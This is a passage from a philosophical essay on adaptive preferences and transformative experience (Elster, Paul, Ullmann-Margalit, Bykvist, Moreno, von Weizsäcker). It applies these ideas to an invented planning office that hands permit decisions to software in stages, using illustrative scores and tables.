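People who accept a condition when they have few alternatives may not have adapted to it as the fox did. Elster counts both habituation and resignation as adaptation, but a vote for D3 means one thing if it comes from habituation, another if it comes from resignation, and a third if it comes from convenience.

| Why the officer accepts D3 | The officer's ranking | If returning to D0 became easy |
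|---|---|---|
| Sour grapes | D3 is better, because D0 is out of reach | D0 would regain its appeal |
| Resignation | D0 is still better | The officer would go back |
| Habit | D3 is better, because it is familiar | The officer would hesitate, then get used to D0 |
| Convenience | D3 is better, because it saves effort | The officer would stay in D3 |

Resigned officers still prefer to decide cases themselves, but they have stopped asking to. Some of the people described in the literature on deprivation may be resigned in this way. A woman who accepts a low wage without complaint may want a higher one as much as anybody but see no point in saying so. An office can find resigned officers by asking what they would choose if staff and money were no obstacle, instead of whether they are satisfied.

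Habit is closer to sour grapes, because the preference fades once people have lived with something else for a while. But an officer can know and accept that "I've just got used to it" explains the preference, so by Colburn's standard the influence isn't covert. Such a preference is a good reason to avoid needless disruption, but only weak evidence that D3 is better than D0.

Convenience is an ordinary reason, and E0 gave it some weight too. The officers of D0 knew that D3 would save them work but judged that other things mattered more. If E2 gives convenience more weight than E0 did, the standard has shifted even though nothing restricted the officers' options. This seems the most likely explanation for early approvals, when people can still do the work but would rather not. Convenience can also lead to the other three, once officers who took the drafts to save work have fallen out of practice.

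### How much to discount an approval

If officers are likely to be content with D3 whether or not it is an improvement, their contentment is weak evidence that it is one. Suppose D3 has a 50% chance of being an improvement by some agreed test, and officers who haven't adapted would be content in 90% of the cases where it is an improvement and 30% of the cases where it isn't. Learning that they are content then raises the chance of an improvement to 75%. If adapted officers would be content in 90% and 80% of those cases respectively, learning that they are content raises the chance only to about 53%.

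Discounting officers' contentment for adaptation can leave almost no evidence in D3's favor, but it doesn't make their contentment evidence against D3. Even if officers had certainly adapted, D3 might be an excellent arrangement that they would have approved of anyway. To show that D3 is worse, an office needs other evidence, such as the error rate on a fixed test or what happens to people who appeal.

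An adapted group's complaints deserve more attention than its praise. With the same invented figures, adapted officers would be unhappy in 10% of the cases where D3 is an improvement and in 20% of those where it isn't, so learning that they are unhappy lowers the chance of an improvement from 50% to about 33%. Elster makes a related point about freedom, that people who want many things they can't have are less likely to have adjusted their wants to what they can get. If some officers in D3 still ask to decide cases themselves, even though no one has been able to grant this for years, then not everyone has adapted, and the others' contentment is somewhat easier to believe.

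## L. A. Paul on choices that change the chooser

Elster's fox turns against grapes because it can't have them. What people care about can also change because of something they freely chose to do. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people often can't make such a choice rationally by thinking about what the new life would be like.

Paul's best-known example, described in Oxford University Press' *Vampires and life decisions*, is a fictional person who gets a single chance to become a vampire. They would gain immortal strength and intense new senses, but would have to drink animal blood and sleep in a coffin. All their friends have already become vampires. The friends love their new lives and would never go back, but say that a human has to become a vampire to understand why. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) questions this advice because the bite may have twisted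 what the friends want. Staff in D0 would have a similar doubt if they asked officers from a council already in D3 whether to follow.

### Two ways an experience can change someone

An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like, which they couldn't have learned without having it. Paul borrows Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the physical facts about colour but still learns something when she first sees red. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is also epistemically transformative, though it rarely changes a person's outlook.

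An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or their idea of who they are. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that do both. The main real-life example is having a first child, but joining the military or emigrating can also be transformative.

### Why the calculation stalls

Standard decision theory tells people to choose the option with the highest expected value. To find it, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

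expected value = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome)

In *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, Paul (2015) imagines a couple using a rough version of this method to decide whether to have a child. They think about how life as parents might turn out, how likely each possibility is, and how good it would be for them. They then compare the result with staying childless. Paul argues that they can't say how good each possibility would be, because that depends largely on what being a parent is like, and they can't know this until they are parents.

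Better estimates of the probabilities wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the couple knew they had a 70% chance of enjoying parenthood and a 30% chance of disliking it. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one −10, the expected value is 4. If the bad outcome is worth −40, the expected value is −5. To tell which figure is right, the couple would have to know how intense the dislike would be, and Paul thinks they can learn that only from experience. Rules for choosing without probabilities have the same problem. Under the "maximin" rule, for example, the couple would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so they would still need to know how bad the worst outcome is.

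Prospective parents could try to decide by what they do know, such as the cost. Paul replies that what parenthood is like may matter enough to outweigh everything else.

Even a couple who could foresee every detail would face a second difficulty, because having a child may change their preferences. They may later rate at 20 a life they now rate at −10. The formula needs one value but includes no rule for whose preferences should supply it. In the vampire case, Paul asks whether the human's assessment or the vampire's should count. The planning office has the same problem, since D3 scores 20 under E0 and 75 under E3.

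Paul's argument applies to refusals too. A couple who stay childless because they imagine they would hate being parents are in no better position than a couple who have children because they imagine they would love it. This weakens some of E0's possible reasons for refusing D3. If officers in D0 refuse because they imagine that hearing appeals all day would be dreary, they may be wrong about the work or about what they would come to enjoy. But their main reason was that a named person should decide a contested permit and answer for the decision. Paul sets moral considerations aside, so her argument doesn't apply to that reason.

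The couple could also ignore their own feelings and rely on statistics. Paul considers Sally, who has always thought that having a child would make her happy. At the time, the research was mixed, but many measures suggested that parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives. If Sally followed the averages, she would stay childless regardless of her feelings, which Paul finds bizarre. Paul therefore thinks prospective parents face a dilemma, because they can decide rationally only by setting aside their own view of parenthood.

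### Choosing in order to find out

Paul suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become, however it turns out. Paul calls this choosing for revelation. It doesn't require a forecast of how good the life will be, and the choice still rests on the person's own wishes.

In *Transformative Experience*, Villiger (2024) surveys the debate and finds that this proposal won little support. One objection is that if the unknown value of being a parent might outweigh every other consideration, as Paul argues, it might outweigh the value of discovery too. Another is that discovery can't help someone choose between two unfamiliar lives, since both offer it. Critics also ask what kind of value discovery has. If it lies in how the new experience feels, nobody can know it in advance. If it lies in something else, such as having a wider range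 of experiences, Paul needs to explain why it can settle the choice when other values of that kind can't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* adds that many of these choices affect someone else, such as the child. This objection is especially strong for a public office. Any curiosity officers have about who they would become in D3 is a poor reason to change how a whole town gets its building permits.

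### What people can learn beforehand

Many critics deny that parenthood is as unknowable as Paul claims. Elizabeth Harman's *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015) argues that people can imagine being a parent, and that even if they couldn't, they could rely on what parents tell them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman points to people who have looked after a much younger sibling, and Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar argument from experiences that resemble parenthood. Someone who has spent years babysitting, or even raising a cat, has some idea of what it is like to have a child.

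Paul replies that looking after other people's children is different in kind from having one's own. Paul also says that if Harman's earlier experience was similar enough, Harman already knew what parenthood was like, and becoming a parent wasn't transformative for her. This second reply saves the theory but narrows it, because whether an experience is transformative then depends on who is having it. The theory may not apply to people who have helped to raise a child.

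Testimony is harder to dismiss. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw. Looking seems rational. Paul objects that people who rely on testimony aren't choosing by what the experience would be like for them, and that they should base a major life choice on values that they themselves assign. But Chang (2015) points out in *Transformative Choices* that people can take testimony into account without blindly following it, so the choice can still be their own.

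If looking into the box changed what people enjoy, their reports about it would be less reassuring, like the reports from the vampires. Harman discusses a related problem, which is that parents are glad their children exist and may wrongly infer that having them made their own lives better. Harman still thinks it is generally reasonable to trust what people say about the value of their lives.

Amy Kind thinks the difficulty lies in the limits of imagination, which vary from person to person and can improve with practice. A person can imagine babysitting for an evening, then for a week, and gradually work up to parenthood. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, cited by Villiger, gives the critics some support. It found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against treating transformative choices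 as a special case, though it doesn't show that people predict either kind of feeling well.

Chang argues that truly unknowable experiences are rare, since most new experiences use abilities people have used before. People can therefore give most of them at least a rough value. They can be sure, for example, that having a child is better than being boiled in oil. That comparison is correct, but it won't help a couple decide between having a child and a childless life they already like.

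For delegation, the critics seem mostly right about what people can know. An officer in D0 has probably heard complaints and checked a colleague's work, so the tasks in D3 are familiar. The officer could also spend a month at a council that already works that way. The change in preferences is harder to resolve, because a month may be too short to show what the officer would want after ten years.

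### Being changed by an event or by a choice

Chang distinguishes two ways a choice can change someone. In the first, something that happens after the choice causes the change. Military training can change a cadet, for example, and the cause may be the training itself rather than how it feels. This fits the planning office better than Paul's model does. An officer who loses the ability to decide cases after years of approving drafts has changed, even if approving drafts never felt new.

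In the second, the choice itself changes the person. Chang imagines a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up a life of luxury to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone. The surgeon may become a different person by making that commitment, before treating any patients. Chang thinks people can give themselves a new reason to choose an option by committing to it.

One objection is that gangsters could then give themselves a reason to shoot someone just by deciding to. Chang replies that the will can create reasons only when a person's other reasons don't settle the matter, so it can't make a terrible option reasonable. Whether the will can create reasons at all is still controversial.

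Chang concludes that only changes of the second kind challenge ordinary theories of rational choice. If so, gradual delegation poses no such challenge, because officers who approve a drafting tool to save time change afterwards, through the work, rather than by committing themselves to a new way of life.

### When no single step is transformative

Love is an example of a large change that comes in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who smile at each other, have coffee and later go to dinner. None of these steps is transformative, but decades later they have a bond they couldn't have imagined at the start, and it has changed what they want from life. The entry asks whether every step towards a transformation could be rational even if nobody could rationally make the whole leap at once.

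Paul's argument doesn't rule this out. E1 has used the drafting tool for years, so E1 can easily imagine D2. E1's preferences may also change only slightly on the way there, so the ordinary calculation works well enough. It fails when someone in D0 tries to compare D0 with D3, but nobody in the planning story has to make that comparison.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit described this kind of case in *Opting*, long before Paul's book. She discusses irreversible personal decisions that change someone's basic beliefs and desires, and sorts them by what the person believes at the time.

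| | Believes there is a choice to make | Sees that the change is a big one |
|---|---|---|
| Opting | Yes | Yes |
| Converting | No | Yes |
| Drifting | Yes | No |

Someone who leaves their country for good, knowing what is at stake, is opting. They remember the option they turned down and may measure their life against it for years. A religious convert feels there is no alternative and usually comes to see their old life as wrong. A drifter makes one ordinary decision after another and sees only later how much they mattered together. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can end up locked into a career or a marriage without ever having definitely decided on it.

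The planning office drifts. Its officers know they are voting on D1, D2 and D3, but they never see themselves as deciding whether people should stop deciding permits. They probably won't look back on D0 as an option they rejected, because nobody asked them to reject it. They also can't choose for revelation, because they don't realise they are about to become different people.

The fit isn't perfect, because Ullmann-Margalit excludes decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. A closer match would be someone who lets an AI assistant word their messages, then decide which invitations they accept, and eventually choose which friendships they keep up. But groups can change in this way too. Sebo and Paul (2021) argue in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* that transformative experiences limit how well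 people can plan, both individually and collectively.

Small steps can also be a sensible way to approach a big decision. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that someone unsure about marriage could live with their partner first, and that an academic with a job offer abroad could teach there for a term first. Unlike someone who is drifting, a person making these trials can go back after each one and knows which big decision they are working towards.

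The method has a weakness, however. Ullmann-Margalit expects that the final decision will no longer seem big to the academic when it comes. As with Elster's farm labourer, this could be because the academic has learned what life there is like or has just got used to it. An office that tries out D2 for five years before making it permanent has the same problem.

An office can try to avoid drifting by asking at the first step where that step is likely to lead. In the invented scores, E0 gives 50 to D0, 60 to D1 and 20 to D3. Suppose these scores can serve as values in an expected-value calculation, and that D1 leads to D3 with probability p and otherwise lasts. The expected score of approving D1 is then

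60(1 − p) + 20p = 60 − 40p

This falls below 50 when p is greater than 25%. If E0 thinks the drafting tool is more likely than that to lead to D3, E0 should refuse it, even though E0 prefers D1 to D0. The calculation is only as good as E0's reasons for giving D3 a low score. A belief about who should answer for decisions is a better reason for that score than a guess about what the job would feel like.

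### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a policy that steers people's choices, while leaving them free to choose otherwise, should make them better off "as judged by themselves". An employer might enrol all its staff in a pension and let them opt out. If the staff wanted a secure old age before they joined and still want one when they retire, this test has a clear answer.

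Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test gives no unique answer for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they went. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had. He eventually had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy. If he had stayed childless, he might have been equally happy to have avoided becoming boring. On whether he chose rightly, she writes, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

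The planning office's invented scores show what result the test would give for gradual delegation. For each pair of conditions, the table shows which one people living in each would prefer.

| Comparison | People in the earlier condition prefer | People in the later condition prefer | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 with D1 | D1 | D1 | D1 is better |
| D1 with D2 | D2 | D2 | D2 is better |
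| D2 with D3 | D3 | D3 | D3 is better |
| D0 with D3 | D0 | D3 | No unique answer |

Every step passes the test, because people want to take it beforehand and are glad afterward that they did. Only the comparison between D0 and D3 has no unique answer, because people in each would rather stay where they are. An office could therefore apply the test carefully before and after every step, get a clear yes each time, and never discover that the test gives no answer about the whole path.

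Approval surveys usually give even less information, because they cover only people who have already made the move. Suppose 85% of the staff in D3 say they prefer it to D0. If the office had stayed in D0, 85% of its staff might have said they preferred D0. In that case, most staff would have approved of either choice, so the survey can't show which was better. Surveys of applicants have the same problem, because applicants may be content with whichever system they are used to.

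A survey of a similar council that stayed in D0 would help. If its staff, having learned how D3 works, also prefer D3, the test favours D3. If both groups prefer D0, the test favours D0. The test is inconclusive if each group prefers its own condition or each prefers the other's. The two councils would have to be alike in other ways, and the survey in D3 would have to include people who left because they disliked D3.

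Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfarist criteria, which look at how well people's lives go, may settle cases where people's own judgments don't. A council could measure its officers' stress, for instance, or how long applicants wait. But Paul and Sunstein warn that some goods may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. D3 gives applicants an answer in minutes, for example, while D0 gives them a person who has read their neighbours' letters. Richard Pettigrew proposes a different approach, which is to combine the values that a person holds at different times.

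## Bykvist on well-being when preferences depend on the life lived

Pettigrew would judge a life using the values that a person holds at different times. Bykvist uses each set of attitudes to judge only the life in which the person holds them.

Bykvist's two opening examples involve a choice that will change what the person prefers. In one, a philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they choose. In the other, someone is deciding whether to marry. If they marry, they will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that their marriage falls short, and wish they were single. If they stay single, they will expect less of marriage and wish they were married.

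These preferences can't show which life is better until someone decides which of them count. The problem also affects philosophers who think well-being takes more than getting what one wants. Some hold that a good life contains something objectively worthwhile that the person also endorses. If philosophy and fiddling are equally worthwhile and preferences break the tie, these philosophers still have to say which preferences break it.

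### Attitudes in rows, lives in columns

Bykvist's grid is laid out like the planning office's scores, with a row for the attitudes held in each life and a column for each life judged. Unlike in the office's scores, zero has a meaning here. It means that the person is neutral about the life, while a positive number means that they favour it and a negative number means that they dislike it. The grid might look like this.

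| Attitudes while living as | Oxford philosopher | Swedish fiddler |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford philosopher | 0 | −2 |
| Swedish fiddler | 6 | 8 |

And this could be the grid for the person who is thinking of marrying.

| Attitudes while living as | Married | Single |
|---|---|---|
| Married | −2 | 0 |
| Single | 8 | 6 |

Favouring something, such as a life, means being drawn to it, being glad of it, or seeing it in a good light, and not merely preferring it to its absence. Most people would rather not have a headache, but they are neutral about not having one, and its absence is not a positive good for them. If it were, people could improve their lives by acquiring new aversions and then avoiding the things they had come to dislike.

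The grid is greatly simplified: all the lives are equally long, and the person keeps the same attitudes throughout each life and has some attitude to every life in the grid. Each number represents an attitude to a life as a whole, including the order in which things happen.

### Two principles that conflict

Bykvist's first principle, World-Bound Well-Being, holds that a life is good for a person if, and only if, they would favour it while living it. His second, Dominance, ranks one life above another if the person would prefer it whichever of the two they were living. The circle among officers, software and consultants rests on Dominance.

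His test case consists only of numbers, so suppose that the lives are one in a city and one in a village.

| Attitudes while living in | City | Village |
|---|---|---|
| City | 0 | −2 |
| Village | 8 | 6 |

In the city, the person is neutral about city life and would dislike the village. In the village, they like village life but think they would like the city even more.

World-Bound Well-Being implies that the city life is not good for this person and the village life is, because they score the city life 0 and the village life 6 when living each life. A life that isn't good for someone can't be better for them than one that is, so the city life is not better than the village life. But the person prefers the city life in both rows, by 0 to −2 and by 8 to 6. Dominance therefore implies that the city life is better, which contradicts the previous conclusion.

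The argument uses only the order of the numbers within each row and whether a number is above zero, so it doesn't require comparing the strength of feelings between the two rows.

### Other ways out

One response is that the rows would agree if the person were fully informed and reasoned well. Bykvist doubts this, because what an informed person wants still depends on their character, and the two lives may produce very different characters. Information does help when a wish depends on its own survival. Someone who wants to be married only if they would still want it later will lose interest on learning that they wouldn't. But ideals don't depend on their own survival. A person who wants to be honest in ten years' time wants this even if they will have stopped caring about honesty by then. E0's belief that a named person should answer for a contested permit seems to be an ideal of this kind,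 so the news that the office will stop believing it gives E0 no reason to drop it.

One could instead define ideal attitudes as those that track what is objectively desirable. The rows would then agree, but the attitudes would be redundant, because a person's good would be whatever is objectively desirable in their life. Such attitudes also couldn't break ties, since an ideal person would be indifferent between two equally desirable lives.

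Making betterness relative to the attitudes held in a particular life also removes the contradiction. Neither life is good relative to the attitudes held in the city, while both are good relative to those held in the village. But Bykvist calls this response a last resort.

Another option is to go by the preferences the person actually has. If that means the preferences they end up with, the philosopher's life is best only if they become a philosopher, and the fiddler's is best only if they become a fiddler. The person would have to know what they are going to do before they could work out what they should do, so the theory couldn't help them decide. Using the preferences people have in the real world would avoid this problem. But a child whom a couple could have conceived and didn't has no such preferences, so the theory couldn't compare the lives that child might have led. It would also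 evaluate the fiddler's life in Sweden by the preferences of the philosopher who stayed in Oxford.

Economists might prefer to drop World-Bound Well-Being and work only with comparisons. Suppose a person would detest two lives equally, at −20, if they lived the first, and love both equally, at 20, if they lived the second. Whichever life they live, they are indifferent between the two, so a theory that uses only comparisons has to call the lives equally good. Bykvist finds this absurd, since the person would hate living one and love living the other. The circle is also a problem for such a theory.

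Adding up the columns gives the same result in that example, because both columns total 0. This method also counts attitudes that seem irrelevant to the choice. Suppose a person would score life 1 at 0 and life 2 at 20, whichever of the two they were living. Life 2 looks clearly better. Now add a third possible life, in which they would score life 1 at 50 and life 2 at 5. The column totals become 50 for life 1 and 45 for life 2, so life 1 comes out ahead because of how the person would feel in the third life.

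The last option is to use the whole row, so that a person's well-being depends on their attitudes to all the lives they could have led. For example, unmet preferences might be bad for people. But someone living the life they love most may still prefer their third choice to their fourth, and that preference goes unmet because they are living neither. It would be odd if this made them worse off. The view could instead count only the absence of better lives, but Bykvist replies that "the absence of a good does not make a bad".

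### Judging each life from inside it

Bykvist's own answer uses only the numbers on the grid's diagonal from top left to bottom right, which represent the person's attitude to each life while living it. One life is better for a person than another if they would favour the first, while living it, more than they would favour the second while living that one.

The village scores 6 and the city 0, so the village is better. In the sample grid for the philosopher, fiddling beats Oxford by 8 to 0. In the marriage grid, staying single beats marrying by 6 to −2, even though a person who stays single will wish they were married.

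This view keeps World-Bound Well-Being, since a life is good if its number on the diagonal is positive. It gives up Dominance, because the village counts as better even though the person would prefer the city from either place. A villager who thinks, "I'd be better off in the city," is wrong on this view. As a villager, they give the city an 8, but if they had lived there, they would have felt neutral about it. The verdict also stays the same whichever life the person chooses, unlike the verdict of the theory based on actual preferences.

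### Comparing one self's feelings with another's

All three of those verdicts compare a positive number with zero or a negative one, so they don't require a measure of how strong the preferences are. Most real choices probably do. Suppose that a person would favour the first life at 5 while living it, and the second at 8 while living that one. Doubling every number in the first row changes none of the preferences in that row, but the first life then scores higher, by 10 to 8. The diagonal view therefore needs a common scale for the strength of the preferences a person would have in two lives, only one of which can be lived.

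Bykvist points out that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also suggests measuring how much someone favours a thing by how strongly they prefer it to something they are neutral about. The comparison is then between differences in preference. His opponents also need to compare such differences if they want to say that one self's preference is stronger than another's.

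That shows the problem is widespread, but it doesn't supply the common scale. Survey scores won't either, because people change what they mean by a given score. A person who now reports 8 may be no happier than when they reported 5.

### Regret

Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) presented an earlier version of the view as an account of what it is prudent to do when a choice will shape one's preferences. Dennis McKerlie replied that regret should count as well, giving the example of someone who is satisfied with their career but deeply regrets never having written a book that expressed their best ideas.

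A simple way to include regret is to take the person's score for the life they are living and subtract the amount by which they prefer the best alternative.

| Attitudes while living | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Life 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Life 2 | 20 | 10 |

On the diagonal, where each life is scored by the preferences of someone living it, life 2 scores 10 and life 1 scores 5. But someone living life 2 would score life 1 ten points higher than their own life. Subtracting those ten points as regret lowers life 2's score to 0, which ranks it below life 1.

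Bykvist rejects the adjustment because it counts regret twice. The 10 stands for the person's attitude to the whole of life 2, so it already reflects any regret they feel in it. The adjustment can also give badly wrong results. A person who strongly favours their life, at 20, but can imagine a blissful one that they would score at 100 would end up at −60, even if nobody could give them the blissful life.

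The reply works as long as people take everything into account when they judge their lives as a whole. It is weaker if losing something also leaves a person unable to imagine it, since they would then feel no regret to take into account. But the adjustment wouldn't detect that loss either.

McKerlie (2007), in *Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time, and Well-Being*, considers decisions that affect a later time when the person will hold different values. Some philosophers would count both sets of values, some only the present ones, and some only the later ones. Bykvist (2007) replied in *Comments on Dennis McKerlie's ‘Rational Choice, Changes in Values over Time’*, agreeing with most of McKerlie's points and conceding some of the difficulties for his own theory.

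### Contentment that someone has arranged

If a life is better the more a person favours it while living it, one way to improve people's lives is to make them easier to please. Their circumstances could stay the same, or even get worse, as long as their attitudes improved enough.

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, describes a milder version in which nobody manipulates anyone. Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would acquire a banker's tastes, and become a successful banker. Voorhoeve scores each combination of situation and tastes from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst possible combination in Paul's view at the time and 1 is the best. A score of 0.8 means Paul would be indifferent between that combination and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst.

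| Paul's tastes when judging | Struggling artist with an artist's tastes | Successful banker with a banker's tastes |
|---|---|---|
| An artist's | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A banker's | not given | 1 |

If each life is judged by the tastes Paul would have in it, banking scores 1 and art scores 0.8. Yet Paul the artist thinks a life devoted to art is superior, and he doesn't want to become someone who no longer appreciates art. Voorhoeve argues that such wishes matter a great deal. Being committed to a cause or a friend involves wanting to go on caring about them, so a person with no preferences about their own values would have no real commitments. Judging only by Paul's later tastes ignores his present interest in what he becomes, but judging only by his present tastes would count him as badly off even as a successful banker, by standards that would then mean nothing to him. Voorhoeve therefore suggests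 measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different outlooks can all recognise as valuable.

The comparison of 1 with 0.8 also depends on giving each set of tastes the same top score. If bankers feel less strongly about even the best banking life than artists do about art, the artist's life might score higher, so a defender of the diagonal view could dispute the numbers. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact figures. As long as Paul would be more satisfied as a banker, the diagonal view gives no weight to his not wanting to become one.

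### What the screening leaves out

Bykvist can exclude the cruder cases of arranged contentment, such as contentment that comes from drugs or threats, because he assumes that every attitude in the grid has already passed whatever screening a theory of well-being requires. Attitudes that pass are rational, autonomous, authentic and about the person's own life. Paul's change of tastes could still pass, because Voorhoeve also sets aside changes that come from coercion or oppression.

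The assumption is fair in a paper about a different problem, but in gradual delegation it is the very point in dispute. People who distrust E3's contentment with D3 do so because they suspect it wouldn't pass. If it doesn't, the diagonal has no usable number for D3, and the view gives no verdict. To reach one, the council would have to know how E3 would feel about D3 if E3's attitudes had formed in a better way, and there may be no definite answer.

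The requirement that attitudes concern the person's own life also excludes the main objection to D3 under E0, because officers who think a named person should decide a contested permit are thinking of the applicants and the neighbours. The diagonal view is a theory of how well a life goes for the person who lives it, so the council could use it at most to judge how well its officers are doing in D3, not whether D3 is a good way to decide permits.

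### From alternative lives to one life over time

The grid also does not fit a delegation path. In the grid, the lives are alternatives, and the person has fixed attitudes in each. An officer who goes from D0 to D3 lives one life in which their attitudes change, so no single row describes the officer.

Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, adapts the grid to this situation by replacing lives with periods of one life. In his example, taken from Thomas Nagel, a young person prefers their adventurous life to the quiet old age they expect, but later prefers the quiet life.

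| Attitudes held in | Youth | Old age |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | 4 | 1 |
| Old age | 1 | 2 |

The comparison again uses the diagonal values, which make youth the better period by 4 to 2. Bykvist now calls this approach "diagonalism". He supports it with the idea that a period can be good for someone only if it resonates with them at the time. Diagonalism also works when people can't grasp other parts of their lives. A child may be unable to understand adult life, and the adult may have forgotten childhood, but each can still have an attitude to the present. This makes the view useful for the transformative experiences that Paul describes.

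Comparing periods doesn't settle whether a path was worth taking. Suppose that an officer's years in D0 score 50 and their years in D3 score 75. By diagonalism, the later years are better. But if the office had stopped at D1, those later years might have scored 80. Judging whether the path was worth taking means comparing different possible lives and different times at once. Bykvist recognises that attitudes can vary across both lives and times, but his 2022 paper deals only with change over time.

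People also care about times other than the present, and about the order in which things happen. Someone may want their major work published, finish it, and then be in a coma when it comes out. Bykvist thinks that getting this wish makes their life as a whole go better, although it doesn't improve any particular period. An officer who always wanted a full career of deciding cases by hand could find each period of delegation better than the last and still miss a benefit that belongs to the whole career. How much such wishes should count remains open, but Bykvist suggests that this may depend on how long the person held them, how they came about, how psychologically connected the person is between the time of the wish and the time it concerns, and whether what they wanted was worthwhile. The origin of a preference may therefore still matter, even though the screening was supposed to have dealt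 with it.

### "Better for" and "better off"

Moreno (2025) argues in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* that diagonalism merges two questions. Suppose someone receives a watch and a ring when young and keeps both for life.

| Attitudes held in | Watch | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | 10 | −5 |
| Old age | −3 | 7 |

Each row total is how well off the person is at that stage of life, given what they care about then, which is 5 when young and 4 when old. Each column total is how good that object is for the person over their whole life, which is 7 for the watch and 2 for the ring. Both measures make sense, and both give the same lifetime total of 9.

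Periods of life are harder to think about because a person both holds attitudes during a period and has attitudes about it. Moreno uses "better off" for the total of a row and "better for" for the total of a column. A friend who wants to offer comfort when it is most needed should look at the rows to find when the person is worst off. Someone wondering whether an additional period would improve a life should look at the columns.

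Bykvist gives a counterexample to measuring well-being by rows, where each row holds a person's attitudes at one time. In youth, a person dislikes being young (−2) but looks forward to old age (2). In old age, they dislike the memory of their youth even more (−4) and enjoy being old (4). Each row adds up to 0, so the person seems no better off in old age, although their life has clearly improved. Moreno can reply that the columns, which hold the attitudes towards each period, add up to −6 for youth and 6 for old age, so old age is still a better period for them.

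Moreno also suggests why the diagonal seems right. A young person who loves grapes may know that they will dislike them in old age. They would enjoy some now, but they don't care whether their older self eats any. If each self is happy to let the other decide in this way, only the numbers on the diagonal measure anything that matters to anyone. But if the young person does care what happens in old age, Moreno sees no reason to exclude that from their well-being when young.

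This is a good diagnosis of many examples, but Moreno's alternative has the drawback of implying that how well off someone is at twenty can depend on what happens when they are seventy. To make this seem less strange, Moreno imagines a young person whose hope for a better future makes their present life worth living. But the person feels that hope at twenty, and would feel it even if the better future never came. Bykvist can count the pleasure of hoping toward the person's well-being at twenty without counting what happens fifty years later.

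Moreno's distinction still helps interpret what an officer in D0 says about D3. One officer may mean, "I'd hate to spend my days hearing appeals," and have no objection if later colleagues do so happily. That officer can leave the verdict on D3 to the people who will work in it. Another may object now to software one day refusing somebody's permit, no matter who works there by then or how content they are. Leaving the verdict to the later officers would ignore that objection.

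## What a series of improvements shows when preferences adapt

Bykvist's view requires a common scale for the feelings of different selves. Von Weizsäcker tries to do without one. He wants economists to keep judging an economy by the preferences of the people in it, even if the economy shapes those preferences. But people may prefer whichever of A and B they are used to. Von Weizsäcker notes that economists would then seem to be advising people to stay where they are, which leaves no room for progress.

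He proposes asking whether people can get from A to B in steps that each look like an improvement at the time. If they can, and no such series leads back from B to A, then B is in one sense ahead of A. The planning office's approvals form a series of this kind, so his theory is a direct attempt to show that stepwise approval can amount to progress in this sense.

### Preferring what one already has

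If people live in the same condition for long enough, their preferences settle into what von Weizsäcker calls the preferences induced by that condition. In his simplest model this takes a single period, so E1 is the office with the preferences that D1 induces. A series of conditions is an improving sequence if people approve each step according to these induced preferences.

His main assumption is preference conservatism, which means that if people accustomed to x prefer y to x, they will still prefer y once they are accustomed to it. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. People with such preferences never regret a change they wanted, though they may resist one they would later be glad of. Preferences that never change also satisfy the assumption, so the theory includes the standard economic theory, which treats preferences as fixed,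 as a special case.

There is some evidence that preferences adapt in favor of what people already have. In experiments, people value a coffee mug more if they happen to own it. Von Weizsäcker also describes the opposite case, in which someone sells a piano for €500, starts to miss it, and buys a similar one for €700. Both deals seemed like improvements, but the person ends up with a similar piano and €200 less. He expects people to learn not to do this, and evolution to have selected against those who didn't.

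He also treats the success of stable, free societies as a kind of proof, arguing that nobody could plan for people who kept turning against their own past choices. The economist Christoph Vanberg (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, agrees that people often favour what they are used to, but replies that this proof covers only two possibilities, and that other kinds of preference change could also leave behaviour fairly predictable.

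The late-career endoscopists who tried polyp-detection software and then switched it off look like a counterexample, since they wanted a change and then went back. Von Weizsäcker attributes such regrets to mistaken expectations about a change. This explanation is plausible here because the doctors hadn't known how often the software would distract them.

### Why the path can't loop

Preference conservatism directly rules out only the shortest loop, from A to B and straight back to A. The council's loop of officers, software and consultants is consistent with preference conservatism, so von Weizsäcker needs further assumptions to rule out longer loops like this one.

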